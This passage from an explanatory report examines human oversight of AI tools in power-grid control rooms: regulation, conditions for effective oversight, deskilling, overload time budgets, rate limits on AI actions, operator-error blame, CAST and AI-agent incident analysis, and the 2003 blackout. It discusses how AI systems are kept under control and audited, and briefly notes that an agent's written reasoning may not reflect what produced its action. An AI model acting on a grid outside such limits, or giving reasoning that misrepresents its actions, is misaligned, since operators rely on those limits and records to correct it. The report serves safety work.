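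The operator's personal authority is less explicit than it used to be. PER-001, an older standard, required companies to give operating staff the responsibility and authority to take real-time action. NERC retired it when it rewrote its operating standards, and the duty to act now rests on the company. TOP-001 still requires companies to give operators the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and control equipment. If an AI monitor counts as such equipment, a vendor could not take it down for maintenance without the operator's consent.

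These rules do not require a person to approve every action. Relays and remedial action schemes already act without human approval, and a company could argue that an AI in active control is another such system. The company would still be responsible for the result, because its duties are the same however it chooses to meet them.

### Official advice and state inquiries

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) comes closest to a direct position on active control by AI. Its *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries including the United States, covers the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies write that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety as opposed to data security. They advise companies to limit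 active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure that any process an AI runs can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

CISA states that all of this is voluntary. The guidance does not specify which humans are responsible. Engineers design the safeguards, managers set staffing and buy the tool, and the operator is on shift when something goes wrong. But CISA recommends that companies assign these roles clearly in advance, partly to avoid disputes over liability after an incident.

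State regulators in the United States are still finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives. This definition is much broader than the EU's category and would include forecasting systems. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the answers to decide what rules it needs. The order does not yet specify how much oversight a system must have.

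In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. The review would cover the level of human oversight for each AI system, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). That information would be more useful to a regulator than a count of systems, provided it describes what the human overseer can actually do.

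### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to judge such answers. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only with four things: *causal power* (an available action that would avert the harm), *epistemic access* (enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the action), *self-control* (the ability to decide on the action and follow through) and *fitting intentions* (wanting to reduce the risk). The argument is conceptual and no experiment has tested it as a whole, but it helps locate where oversight would fail.

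An operator who receives advice from a tool such as GridOptions appears to have causal power, because nothing happens without the operator's order. But Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In a control room, a "reject" button could be one if rejecting the AI's plan leaves too little time to prepare another. Lacking a real choice may also change how operators see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and were less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one. The finding does not cover how well they performed.

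Epistemic access requires the operator to know what the AI is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, but it does not require complete knowledge. An error in the state estimate can reach both the AI and the operator's displays, so a wrong recommendation may look right on every screen. CISA's advice to train staff to check an AI's output against other sensor data, such as separate voltage readings, addresses this, but the operator needs a reason to look at that data.

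Working conditions can take away an overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight becomes ineffective even though the person is competent and has a working stop button. A quiet night shift with a reliable AI could have the same effect.

The fourth condition depends partly on whether the work seems worth doing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline cases. Grading is very different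 from grid control, but an operator who must confirm a long series of routine recommendations faces a similar task, and may come to see confirming as a formality. Good intentions can also conflict with other goals. If managers judge a shift by its redispatch costs, its operators have a reason to accept a cheap plan they would otherwise question.

Of these conditions, Article 14 mainly addresses power and knowledge. It requires awareness of automation bias, but awareness will not keep a tired person attentive. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility. If so, a company cannot make an operator morally responsible for an AI's actions simply by writing it into a procedure, because the operator must also have had the means to prevent the harm.

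### The hardest cases and the least practice

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these conditions tend to weaken together. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, she argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. People must still watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

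People are poorly placed both to monitor an automated system and to take over from it. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour without missing things. The person also has to judge whether the system is doing the job properly, even though it is there because it does the job better than a person. Taking over is harder still, because it happens in abnormal situations and the person gets less practice when the machine handles all the normal ones. Knowledge that people seldom use also becomes slower to recall. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

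She also observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency starts without that preparation. On a grid, *situational awareness* is the operator's picture of the present state, including why flows are where they are and what is likely to happen next.

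Later experiments support parts of the argument. Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that then failed (*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, 1995). After full automation, participants took longer to decide and understood the situation less well, though they had perceived the basic information. These problems were smaller after partial automation. This suggests that, at least at the moment of takeover, it is safer for a person to share decisions with the system than to watch a fully automatic one.

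Lack of practice seems to weaken thinking skills more than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control remained mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. A grid operator's work is more like these last tasks, because ordering a breaker open takes little dexterity, but knowing which one to open and noticing a false measurement take a lot of thought.

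A newer comparison comes from medicine and involves AI itself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI, physicians found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months may explain some of the drop. CISA also lists the loss of manual skills as a risk in control systems, but cites no measurements. Researchers have not yet produced a clear equivalent for grid operators, whose simulator training may protect their skills better than a physician's routine does.

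### A time budget for an overloaded line

An overloaded line takes several minutes to heat up, and as it does, its conductors lengthen and sag towards trees or the ground. Grid companies therefore give many lines a short-term emergency rating above the continuous one, often for 15 minutes. An N-1 study that uses the higher rating relies on someone to reduce the flow within that time.

The available time follows from a simple heating formula:

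t = τ × ln[(θ₁ − θ₀) / (θ₁ − θₘ)]

Here θ₀ is the conductor's temperature rise above the surrounding air before the event, θ₁ is the rise it would eventually reach at the new load, and θₘ is the highest permitted rise. τ is the line's thermal time constant, typically 10 to 20 minutes for an overhead line. The eventual rise is approximately proportional to the square of the load.

The two parallel lines from the first section each have a continuous limit of 100 megawatts and carry 60. If one trips, the other carries 120. Setting θₘ to 1 at 100 megawatts gives θ₀ = 0.6² = 0.36 and θ₁ = 1.2² = 1.44. With a time constant of 17 minutes, the remaining line reaches θₘ after t = 17 × ln(1.08/0.44), or about 15 minutes.

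The operator must take at least 20 megawatts off the line in that time. Suppose each megawatt of redispatch takes half a megawatt off this line, so power plants must shift 40 megawatts, and they can shift 10 megawatts a minute. The table gives an illustrative breakdown of the time. The figures for noticing are based on the refresh and estimation times given earlier, and the three minutes for checking an AI's proposal match the earlier example on reliance.

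| Step | Operator alone | Operator with an AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the overload | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Diagnose the cause | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decide, or check the proposal | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Call the plants and shift their output | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 14 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Left over from 15 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

The operator has time to approve each action here, and the AI makes this easier. Skipping approval would save only three minutes, because most of the time goes on understanding the problem and waiting for the plants. The AI saves time only if the operator can read its output quickly. With ACAT, the engineer took about 15 minutes in one scenario, which would have used up all the available time.

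The result is sensitive to the starting conditions. If the line was already carrying 90 megawatts before the flow rose to 120, it starts warmer, and the formula gives about 6 minutes. Redispatch is then too slow, even with the AI. A switching action that takes well under a minute would just fit after a three-minute check, but only if engineers had studied it beforehand. An operator who must also sort through hundreds of alarms, or work out the state of the grid again after hours of watching, could easily run out of time in either case, leaving disconnecting customers as the only option.

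Operators have far more time with planning tools. TenneT's operators look at the next day's schedules the evening before, so they can reject one, ask a colleague and run another study. NERC allows up to 30 minutes to correct a breach of its most critical limits, which also leaves time for a person to approve an action, but an overheating line may reach its own limit sooner.

### When only limits set beforehand can work

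In a cascade, each failure pushes power onto other equipment, which then disconnects too. Suppose that four lines trip at intervals of five seconds. In the 15 seconds between the first trip and the last, the control room receives between one and four new sets of measurements, and the state estimator, which may need up to a minute, has not finished its first calculation. The operator may know that something is badly wrong but cannot diagnose it. If the operator had to approve each action, the response would come too late.

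People can still decide in advance what automatic systems may do. Engineers already do so when they set relays and remedial action schemes. For an AI that acts on equipment, the limits could specify which devices it may use, how far it may move them, under what conditions it must stop and how quickly it may act. The last of these can follow from the operator's reaction time:

r ≤ M / T

where r is the fastest permitted change, M is the margin the grid can afford to lose and T is the time a person needs to notice a problem and stop the AI.

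If a line has 60 megawatts to spare and the operator needs three minutes to notice a harmful trend and intervene, the AI should add no more than 20 megawatts a minute to that line. An AI that adjusts nearby batteries every four seconds, and can add 10 megawatts each time, would use up the margin in 24 seconds. Limiting the rate gives the operator a real chance to intervene, but it also prevents the AI from responding fully to a sudden fault. A utility that needs the fast response has to accept that no person will review it in time, and has to test that response as thoroughly as a protection scheme.

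CISA's guidance allows for this approach. It warns that when an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before people notice them, and it suggests using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to create points at which a person can step in. It also advises companies to define when a process must go back to a system without AI. The people who set these limits need the same four conditions as an operator, but they have weeks instead of minutes. Their main difficulty is predicting the conditions in which the limits will apply, because a margin that is generous on an ordinary day may be far too large in a storm with several lines out of service.

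### The case for keeping human approval

Defenders of approval can accept all this but reply that it applies to only a small part of what AI does on the grid. Most current tools forecast or advise, over minutes, hours or days. CISA argues that keeping a person in the loop adds context the system lacks, helps catch its errors and keeps people trained for emergencies. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases of people identifying automated systems' errors, though they judge the research as a whole to be mixed.

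Conformal prediction can reserve human attention for uncertain cases. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set has a single answer, the machine proceeds alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way made the combined decisions more accurate. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the data used to calibrate the method, so on a grid it would weaken in unusual conditions, when human judgment matters most.

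Critics object that human approval can do harm by giving false reassurance. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies, in work that Sterz and colleagues discuss, and found little evidence that people can perform the oversight the policies ask of them. He warned that requiring oversight may lend legitimacy to flawed systems, and he wants institutions to show that people can oversee a given system before relying on that oversight. For a grid company, this would mean timing its own operators on realistic overloads, with a mix of right and wrong AI recommendations, before counting their approval as a safeguard.

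The argument from training is weaker than it looks. Approving an answer uses different skills from finding one, and the pilots struggled to work things out for themselves. Operators would keep more of that skill if they solved cases before seeing the AI's proposal, which may also limit automation bias. In the overload above, the two columns of the table differ by three minutes. A utility could spare that time on a quiet day with a larger margin, but not during the emergency itself.

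## How an investigation arrives at "operator error"

If a utility counts an operator's approval as a safeguard, any accident that follows an approval can look like the operator's failure. The *operator error label* is a finding that names the operator's act or omission as the cause of an incident. It may be true but incomplete, since the operator often did contribute. But investigators reach it through a series of choices, each of which tends to lead them towards the person nearest the event.

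### From timeline to summary

In an invented incident, a technician working at a substation leaves a signal wired wrongly, so the control room displays show a disconnected line as in service. The state estimator discards the one meter reading that contradicts the signal. An AI tool that uses this estimate recommends opening a busbar coupler to relieve congestion. The operator checks the predicted loadings, which seem safe because they are calculated from the same estimate, and orders the switching. Power moves onto another line, which overloads and disconnects, and 20,000 customers lose supply. Earlier that year, the company had reduced the shift from three operators to two.

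Investigators start by rebuilding the timeline. The control system records the operator's order to the second, and the telephone system may record the operator's voice. An earlier wiring mistake may leave only a ticked box on a work form, and a staffing decision may appear only in the minutes of a meeting. The operator's action is therefore the best documented. If the timeline starts with the AI's recommendation, it leaves out the earlier events.

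The investigators then ask what would have prevented the outage. Correct wiring would have, and an alert about the contradictory reading or a third operator with time to look into it might have. But the easiest change to imagine is the operator rejecting the recommendation, which would have taken a second and cost no money. Nothing in the question favors this answer over the others.

Investigators can ask "why?" about each cause they find, so they have to decide where to stop. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that the cause people identify depends on the purpose of the inquiry, its audience and what they know of the outcome. If investigators stop at the operator, the result is a training course, but if they continue, they reach staffing and purchasing decisions, which an internal investigator may have no authority to question and which could expose the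 company to claims for damages.

Sometimes a rule determines in advance where an investigation stops. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) points out that certification standards treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes badly, the failure can only be the pilot's. A contract for a grid AI could have the same effect by stating that the operator verifies every recommendation. A wrong recommendation would then be within specification, and approving it would be a human error.

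At the end of the inquiry, someone enters a cause code in a database that often has room for only one main cause. "Operator error" is easier to enter there than a combination of a wrong signal, a discarded reading and a short-staffed shift. The published summary leaves out more detail, and news reports leave out more still. Elish recounts that one report on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident opened with the operators' mistakes and discussed the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

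### Judging a decision once the outcome is known

Investigators also know the outcome, which the operator did not know at the time. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Participants read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical event or a patient in therapy, then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. The others also read that one of the four outcomes had really happened, though for most of them this was false.

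In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had occurred. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. One passage described a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A group that wasn't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the passage participants thought mattered. In an investigation, knowing the outcome could make one alarm among a thousand look like an obvious warning.

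Telling people to disregard the outcome helped very little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, participants guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. This is close to an investigator's task of working out what an operator could have foreseen.

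On average, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations, or 0.5 percent of the time. If checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 0.7 percent, the operator can reasonably skip the check. An investigator who knows the AI was wrong might double the odds, put the chance at about 1 percent, and judge the operator careless. The size of this shift is only illustrative, because Fischhoff's outcomes were all much more likely than an error in this example, although he found larger effects for the less likely ones.

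Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures were in 2024 and 2025.

*Outcome bias* affects how people judge the quality of a decision, rather than the probability of an event. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told undergraduates about medical decisions and gambles and how each turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect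 Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and again found the bias.

Two operators might therefore approve equally well-supported recommendations and receive opposite assessments because one recommendation happened to be the bad one in 200. The bias can also discourage caution. If an operator spends ten minutes checking a sound recommendation while congestion costs rise, managers see the cost but no prevented error to justify it. This gives operators another reason to check less.

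None of these experiments tested grid investigators, who have specialist knowledge and months to work. These advantages may reduce the bias, but they also give investigators far more detail for building an account that makes the outcome look obvious.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person absorbs the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. This can happen without anyone intending it, as a result of how designers divide the work, how rules define a malfunction and how journalists tell the story.

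Elish traces the problem to a mismatch between control and responsibility. In aviation, computers took over much of the flying, while the US rule that makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft stayed the same for decades. Grid rules differ somewhat, because NERC's current standards place the duty to act on the company. But a company can meet that duty on paper by assigning every approval to an operator, and then cite the operator's approval after an accident.

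Moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system. Elish expects them soon after highly publicised accidents, and her main cases involve people who knew something was wrong but lacked the information, authority or practical means to correct it. She contrasts these cases with the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose technicians could not see that anything was wrong and whose faults became public only after months of inquiry had assigned responsibility to the manufacturer. An operator with a "reject" button and a misleading screen would closely resemble the people in her main cases.

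Her argument rests on a few well-known cases, which can show how misplaced blame arises but not how often. An experiment on public opinion supports part of it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less. Both also err when an operator fails to catch a machine's wrong recommendation. The participants were members of the public reading about hypothetical cases, so the result is better evidence about blame in headlines and jury verdicts than in expert investigations.

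### Where "70 to 80 percent" comes from

Many industries repeat the claim that human error causes 70 to 80 percent of accidents, which does not seem to come from any single study. Woods and colleagues cite surveys that attributed 70 to 75 percent of incidents in anaesthesia to the human element, and a 1993 Boeing survey that attributed over 70 percent of aviation incidents to flight crews. Such surveys count what investigators concluded, so they reflect all the choices described above. Combining several hundred conclusions does not remove a bias they share.

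The percentages also seem to divide accidents into human and technical ones, although most accidents have several causes. If 75 of 100 accidents involve an operator's mistake, 90 of the same 100 might involve a design flaw. As Elish notes, "human error" generally means an error by the person at the controls, even though errors by designers and managers are human errors too.

The surveys also leave out the accidents people prevented. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous situations that automation could not resolve, and they prevent an accident in 990 of them. Investigators might attribute all ten remaining accidents to human error. The share of accidents attributed to human error would then be 100 percent, even though operators succeeded 99 percent of the time. Managers who read that figure as a measure of operators' unreliability might automate more of the work, which would worsen the loss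 of practice that Bainbridge described.

### How one code changes the count

Data on protection relays show how much such a percentage depends on its categories. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the North American grid, recorded 133 misoperations in 2024. Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* lists the leading causes as relay failure (29 cases), incorrect settings (23), unknown causes (15) and "as-left" errors (15), which are defects left after maintenance or construction, such as an open test switch. It attributes 39 percent of misoperations to human error, 44 percent to equipment failure and 17 percent to other or unknown causes.

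ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) confirms that incorrect settings belong to the human category, along with logic errors, design errors and as-left errors. But the "incorrect settings" code also covers mistakes caused by an inaccurate model of the grid. An engineer could follow the approved method exactly, using a faulty model that someone else maintains, and the resulting mistake would be counted as human error. It would be at least as reasonable to call this a process failure. The table shows the effect of reclassifying all 23 cases this way, and of an equally debatable change in the other direction.

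| How the 2024 cases are coded | Cases in the human category | Share of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Current categories | about 52 | 39% |
| Incorrect settings count as failures of process | about 29 | 22% |
| Incorrect settings stay, and relay failures count as human because people decide when to replace old relays | about 81 | 61% |

The physical events are the same in every row. The 22 percent figure assumes that 39 percent is right for 2024, but ReliabilityFirst also gives 39 percent as the average for 2020 to 2024. The settings and as-left errors alone make up 38 of the 133 cases, so the 2024 share must be at least 29 percent under the current categories and at least 11 percent after the change.

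ReliabilityFirst defines human error as incorrect actions by employees or contractors in documentation, physical design, relay settings, testing and maintenance. The people whose errors caused 39 percent of misoperations were mostly engineers and technicians, and some of them did the work long before the event. None were operators, though the term "human error" may lead a reader to picture someone in a control room.

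The cause codes are not always up to date. ReliabilityFirst reviews the initial submissions every quarter and says that companies often choose not to correct them, or forget to update the cause once they find it. It also says that companies tend to put equipment back into service quickly without a thorough diagnosis, which can let the same fault recur. In 2024, two facilities had four misoperations each and another four had two each. Ending an inquiry early because a cause code has been assigned would make such repeats more likely, whichever category the code belongs to.

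### CAST, step by step

Woods and colleagues propose treating an error as a symptom of something else and as the start of an investigation. They give an example from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because the assistant's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later compared observers and found that they differed widely. The method was at fault because it required people to combine what they saw through a telescope with the sound of a clock. A new assistant would have had the same difficulty, and the remedy was to change the instruments and the task.

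Nancy Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) turns this idea into a procedure. STAMP, her underlying model of accidents, treats safety as a matter of control. Each level of an organisation sets limits on the level below and needs feedback to see whether those limits hold. Investigators look for the places where control or feedback failed. Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, used CAST at a nuclear plant and divided it into the first four steps below. Leveson's own handbook adds the fifth. Applied to the invented outage, they would go as follows:

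1. *Assemble the basic information.* Investigators define the system, the loss and the hazard that led to it, here a line above its limit. They state the constraint that should have held, such as "no switching on an unverified grid state". They list the events without assigning blame, and write down the questions each one raises.
2. *Model the safety control structure.* A diagram shows who or what controls whom, from regulators and managers down to the control room, the AI and the substation. Arrows carry instructions down and feedback up. The diagram for the outage would lack an arrow from the maintenance crew to the control room to confirm that the signals were right after the work.
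3. *Analyse each component.* For each person, department and piece of software, investigators record its responsibilities, what it did, what information it worked from and why its behaviour made sense in that context. The operator approved the switching because every display agreed. The estimator removed the contradictory reading because its designers meant it to remove outliers.
4. *Identify flaws in the structure as a whole.* Investigators look for problems that cut across components, such as poor communication, or changes that nobody reviewed for safety. The reduction from three operators to two belongs here, if it affected how much the shift could check.
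5. *Create an improvement programme.* Someone takes responsibility for each recommendation, and the company checks later whether it worked.

Joe and colleagues investigated the unintended start of an emergency diesel generator. They found that perceived time and schedule pressure had exposed weak coordination within and between departments, "until a human caused the event". They included the person's action in their account but also explained why the established processes did not stop it.

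CAST takes more work than choosing a code, and Joe and colleagues have begun to develop shorter tools that plant staff can learn easily. Investigators still choose the boundary of the system, so a company could leave its board or its AI vendor outside the diagram. But readers of the report can see that boundary and object to it, which is harder with a single code.

### Investigating an AI agent

CAST can include an AI as one component, but investigators then need a way to examine how the AI behaved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework for systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a simulator. It sorts causes into three kinds:

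- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and its "scaffolding", the ordinary software that passes information between the model and its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or false information.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

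Suppose the tool in the outage was such an agent. The wrong signal would be a contextual factor. Software that failed to pass on the discarded meter reading would be a system factor. If the agent received the reading but ignored it, that would be a cognitive error of observation. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident and regard them as results of contextual and system factors. Tracing errors back to these factors guards against replacing "operator error" with an equally uninformative "AI error".

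The two methods need overlapping records. CAST does not prescribe a fixed set of logs, so its column below is derived from the steps above. The other column summarises Ezell and colleagues' list.

| Record | For CAST | For the AI agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Events | SCADA data, alarms, switching orders, calls | Timestamped outputs and actions |
| Information available at the time | Screens as the operator saw them, state estimates, shift notes | Standing instructions, user requests and all outside information the agent received |
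| Reasoning | Interviews with operators, engineers and managers | The agent's written reasoning, if it produces any |
| Equipment and software | Maintenance records, relay settings, test results | Model version and settings, change logs, scaffolding logs, access to the model for re-running the event |
| Tools | State of the simulators and communications in use | Each tool's version, permissions, condition and errors |
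| Organisation | Procedures, staffing, training, budgets, earlier incidents | Outside the framework's main list |

Some of these records disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some customers had agreements under which developers stored nothing. An investigation that first looks for the AI's records after two months may find only the operator's side of the exchange. A utility can reduce this risk by preserving all logs on the day of an incident. If the utility runs the model on its own computers, no one else will have a copy of the logs.

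An agent's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action, so investigators also need to treat it with caution. They can re-run the event with and without the suspect reading to see whether the recommendation changes. For a search method like GridOptions, which produces no written reasoning, the important records are the forecast, the grid model, the weights and the schedules it discarded. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover causes specific to one field, and they have not tested it on a grid incident.

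### The case for holding people responsible

Some errors deserve blame. An operator who has time to check a recommendation, knows that the procedure requires it, and confirms without looking to finish early is at least partly at fault, even if the system was badly designed. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can. A company that treated every lapse as a system problem would have no basis for removing someone who repeatedly ignored the rules.

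Critics of systemic explanations also worry that the excuses could extend to everyone. Woods and colleagues illustrate this with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and causes an explosion. When others blame the organisation, the managers reply that they did not enter the number, and the designers say they followed professional standards. They cite deadlines and budgets, and someone points out that the accusers have the benefit of hindsight. These defences may all be true. But if a short-staffed shift excuses the operator, a tight budget may excuse the manager who reduced the shift, and eventually no one is answerable. A recommendation to "improve safety culture" can protect the people with the most control because it doesn't specify who should act.

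Hindsight affects judgments about managers and designers too. Staffing each shift with two operators may have been sensible given the evidence at the time. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper concedes that investigators who look for unsafe conditions are also prone to hindsight bias, because they may overestimate how noticeable those conditions were.

These objections apply more to vague systemic findings than to methods like CAST, which record what each person and department was responsible for. Such a record could make it easier to hold a manager to account, since it shows who could have changed the staffing and what that person knew. A company may still want to keep discipline separate from the investigation, because operators who expect to lose their jobs over what they say have a reason to say less, and their account may be the only record of what the screens showed.

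### When the label is justified

Woods and colleagues note that a finding of human error makes two claims: that the person's performance was unambiguously flawed, and that it led directly to the bad outcome. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight add what the person needed in order to do better. Together these give five questions that an investigator can answer from evidence:

1. Did a rule or an established practice, in force before the event, require something different?
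2. Did the operator have the information that showed the problem, in a form a person could notice among the other alarms?
3. Did the operator have the authority, the time and a workable alternative?
4. Would most comparable operators have acted differently with the same information?
5. Would acting differently have prevented the outcome or clearly reduced the harm?

The "operator error" label is justified if all five answers are yes, though there are still other causes to report. If any answer is no, the investigator should report the missing condition, such as "the displays did not show the conflict" or "the procedure allowed less time than the check takes".

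The fourth question needs the most care, because Fischhoff's results suggest that investigators cannot simply set aside what they know. A better method is for the company to use a simulator to give the case to perhaps ten operators who have not heard about the incident, mixed with cases in which the AI was right, and record what they do. If seven of the ten approve the AI's recommendation in the incident case, the "operator error" label is not justified. A small company may have to borrow operators from a neighbouring company, since its own will have heard about the incident. Operators will probably be more alert in a test than on an ordinary night shift, so the result will tend to make the original operator look worse.

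In the invented outage, the label fails on the second question, because the estimator had removed the only sign of trouble. Suppose instead that the contradictory reading had stayed on the screen with a warning beside it, that the procedure required the operator to resolve such warnings before switching, that the operator had five minutes, and that nine of ten operators in the simulator stopped to look. If looking would also have revealed the disconnected line, "operator error" would fairly describe the approval. The company would still have to explain the faulty wiring and why a single approval was the only safeguard against it.

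## Five incidents and how their causes were assigned

Real incidents have many causes, and investigators have to decide which ones count. Three of the five incidents below are blackouts on grids with conventional automation. The other two, a fatal crash of a self-driving test car and an interruption to a cloud computing service, involve AI but not grids.

### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

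The blackout of August 14, 2003, began in northern Ohio and affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to FERC and NERC (2012). FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, used alarm software to alert its operators when a line disconnected or a value passed its limit. At 14:14 that software got stuck in an endless loop and stopped issuing alarms, without displaying any message that it had stopped. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, its final report of July 2004, found that FirstEnergy had no way of detecting such a failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, so an operator could still have seen the state of any line by opening the right screen, but operators rely on alarms to know which screen to open.

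At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The stuck alarm program moved with them, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to the computer support staff. By 15:08 they had restarted the first server, but the alarm program was still stuck. The staff saw that every expected program was running and concluded that the problem was solved. They did not test the alarm program or tell the operators that anything had gone wrong.

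| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software freezes | No new alarms and no fault message |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about a line that disconnected briefly at 14:27 | The call, but no alarm or log entry to match it |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Screens that at times take up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of 1 to 3 |
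| 15:05 | A first 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44 percent of its rated load | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same, at 88 percent | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same, at 93 percent | No alarm, but several phone calls from outside |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the support staff that the alarms are not working | The first shared knowledge of the fault |
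| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnects under heavy overload and the cascade begins | |

By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The operators in the control room had learned of the fault only about four minutes earlier. With working alarms, they would have had about 40 minutes from the loss of the first line to decide on this or find a milder remedy.

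The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator and watched over the grids of many companies at once. It should have warned FirstEnergy, but it had lost its own main tool, the state estimator. Shortly after noon, the estimator began to produce results with unacceptably large errors because its model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. He then forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch.

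MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still failed. Another line had disconnected at 14:02, and its status did not reach the model automatically either. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and they learned otherwise only when they phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, about 20 minutes later. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. Without the estimator, MISO could not see that FirstEnergy's area had been failing the N-1 test since 15:05.

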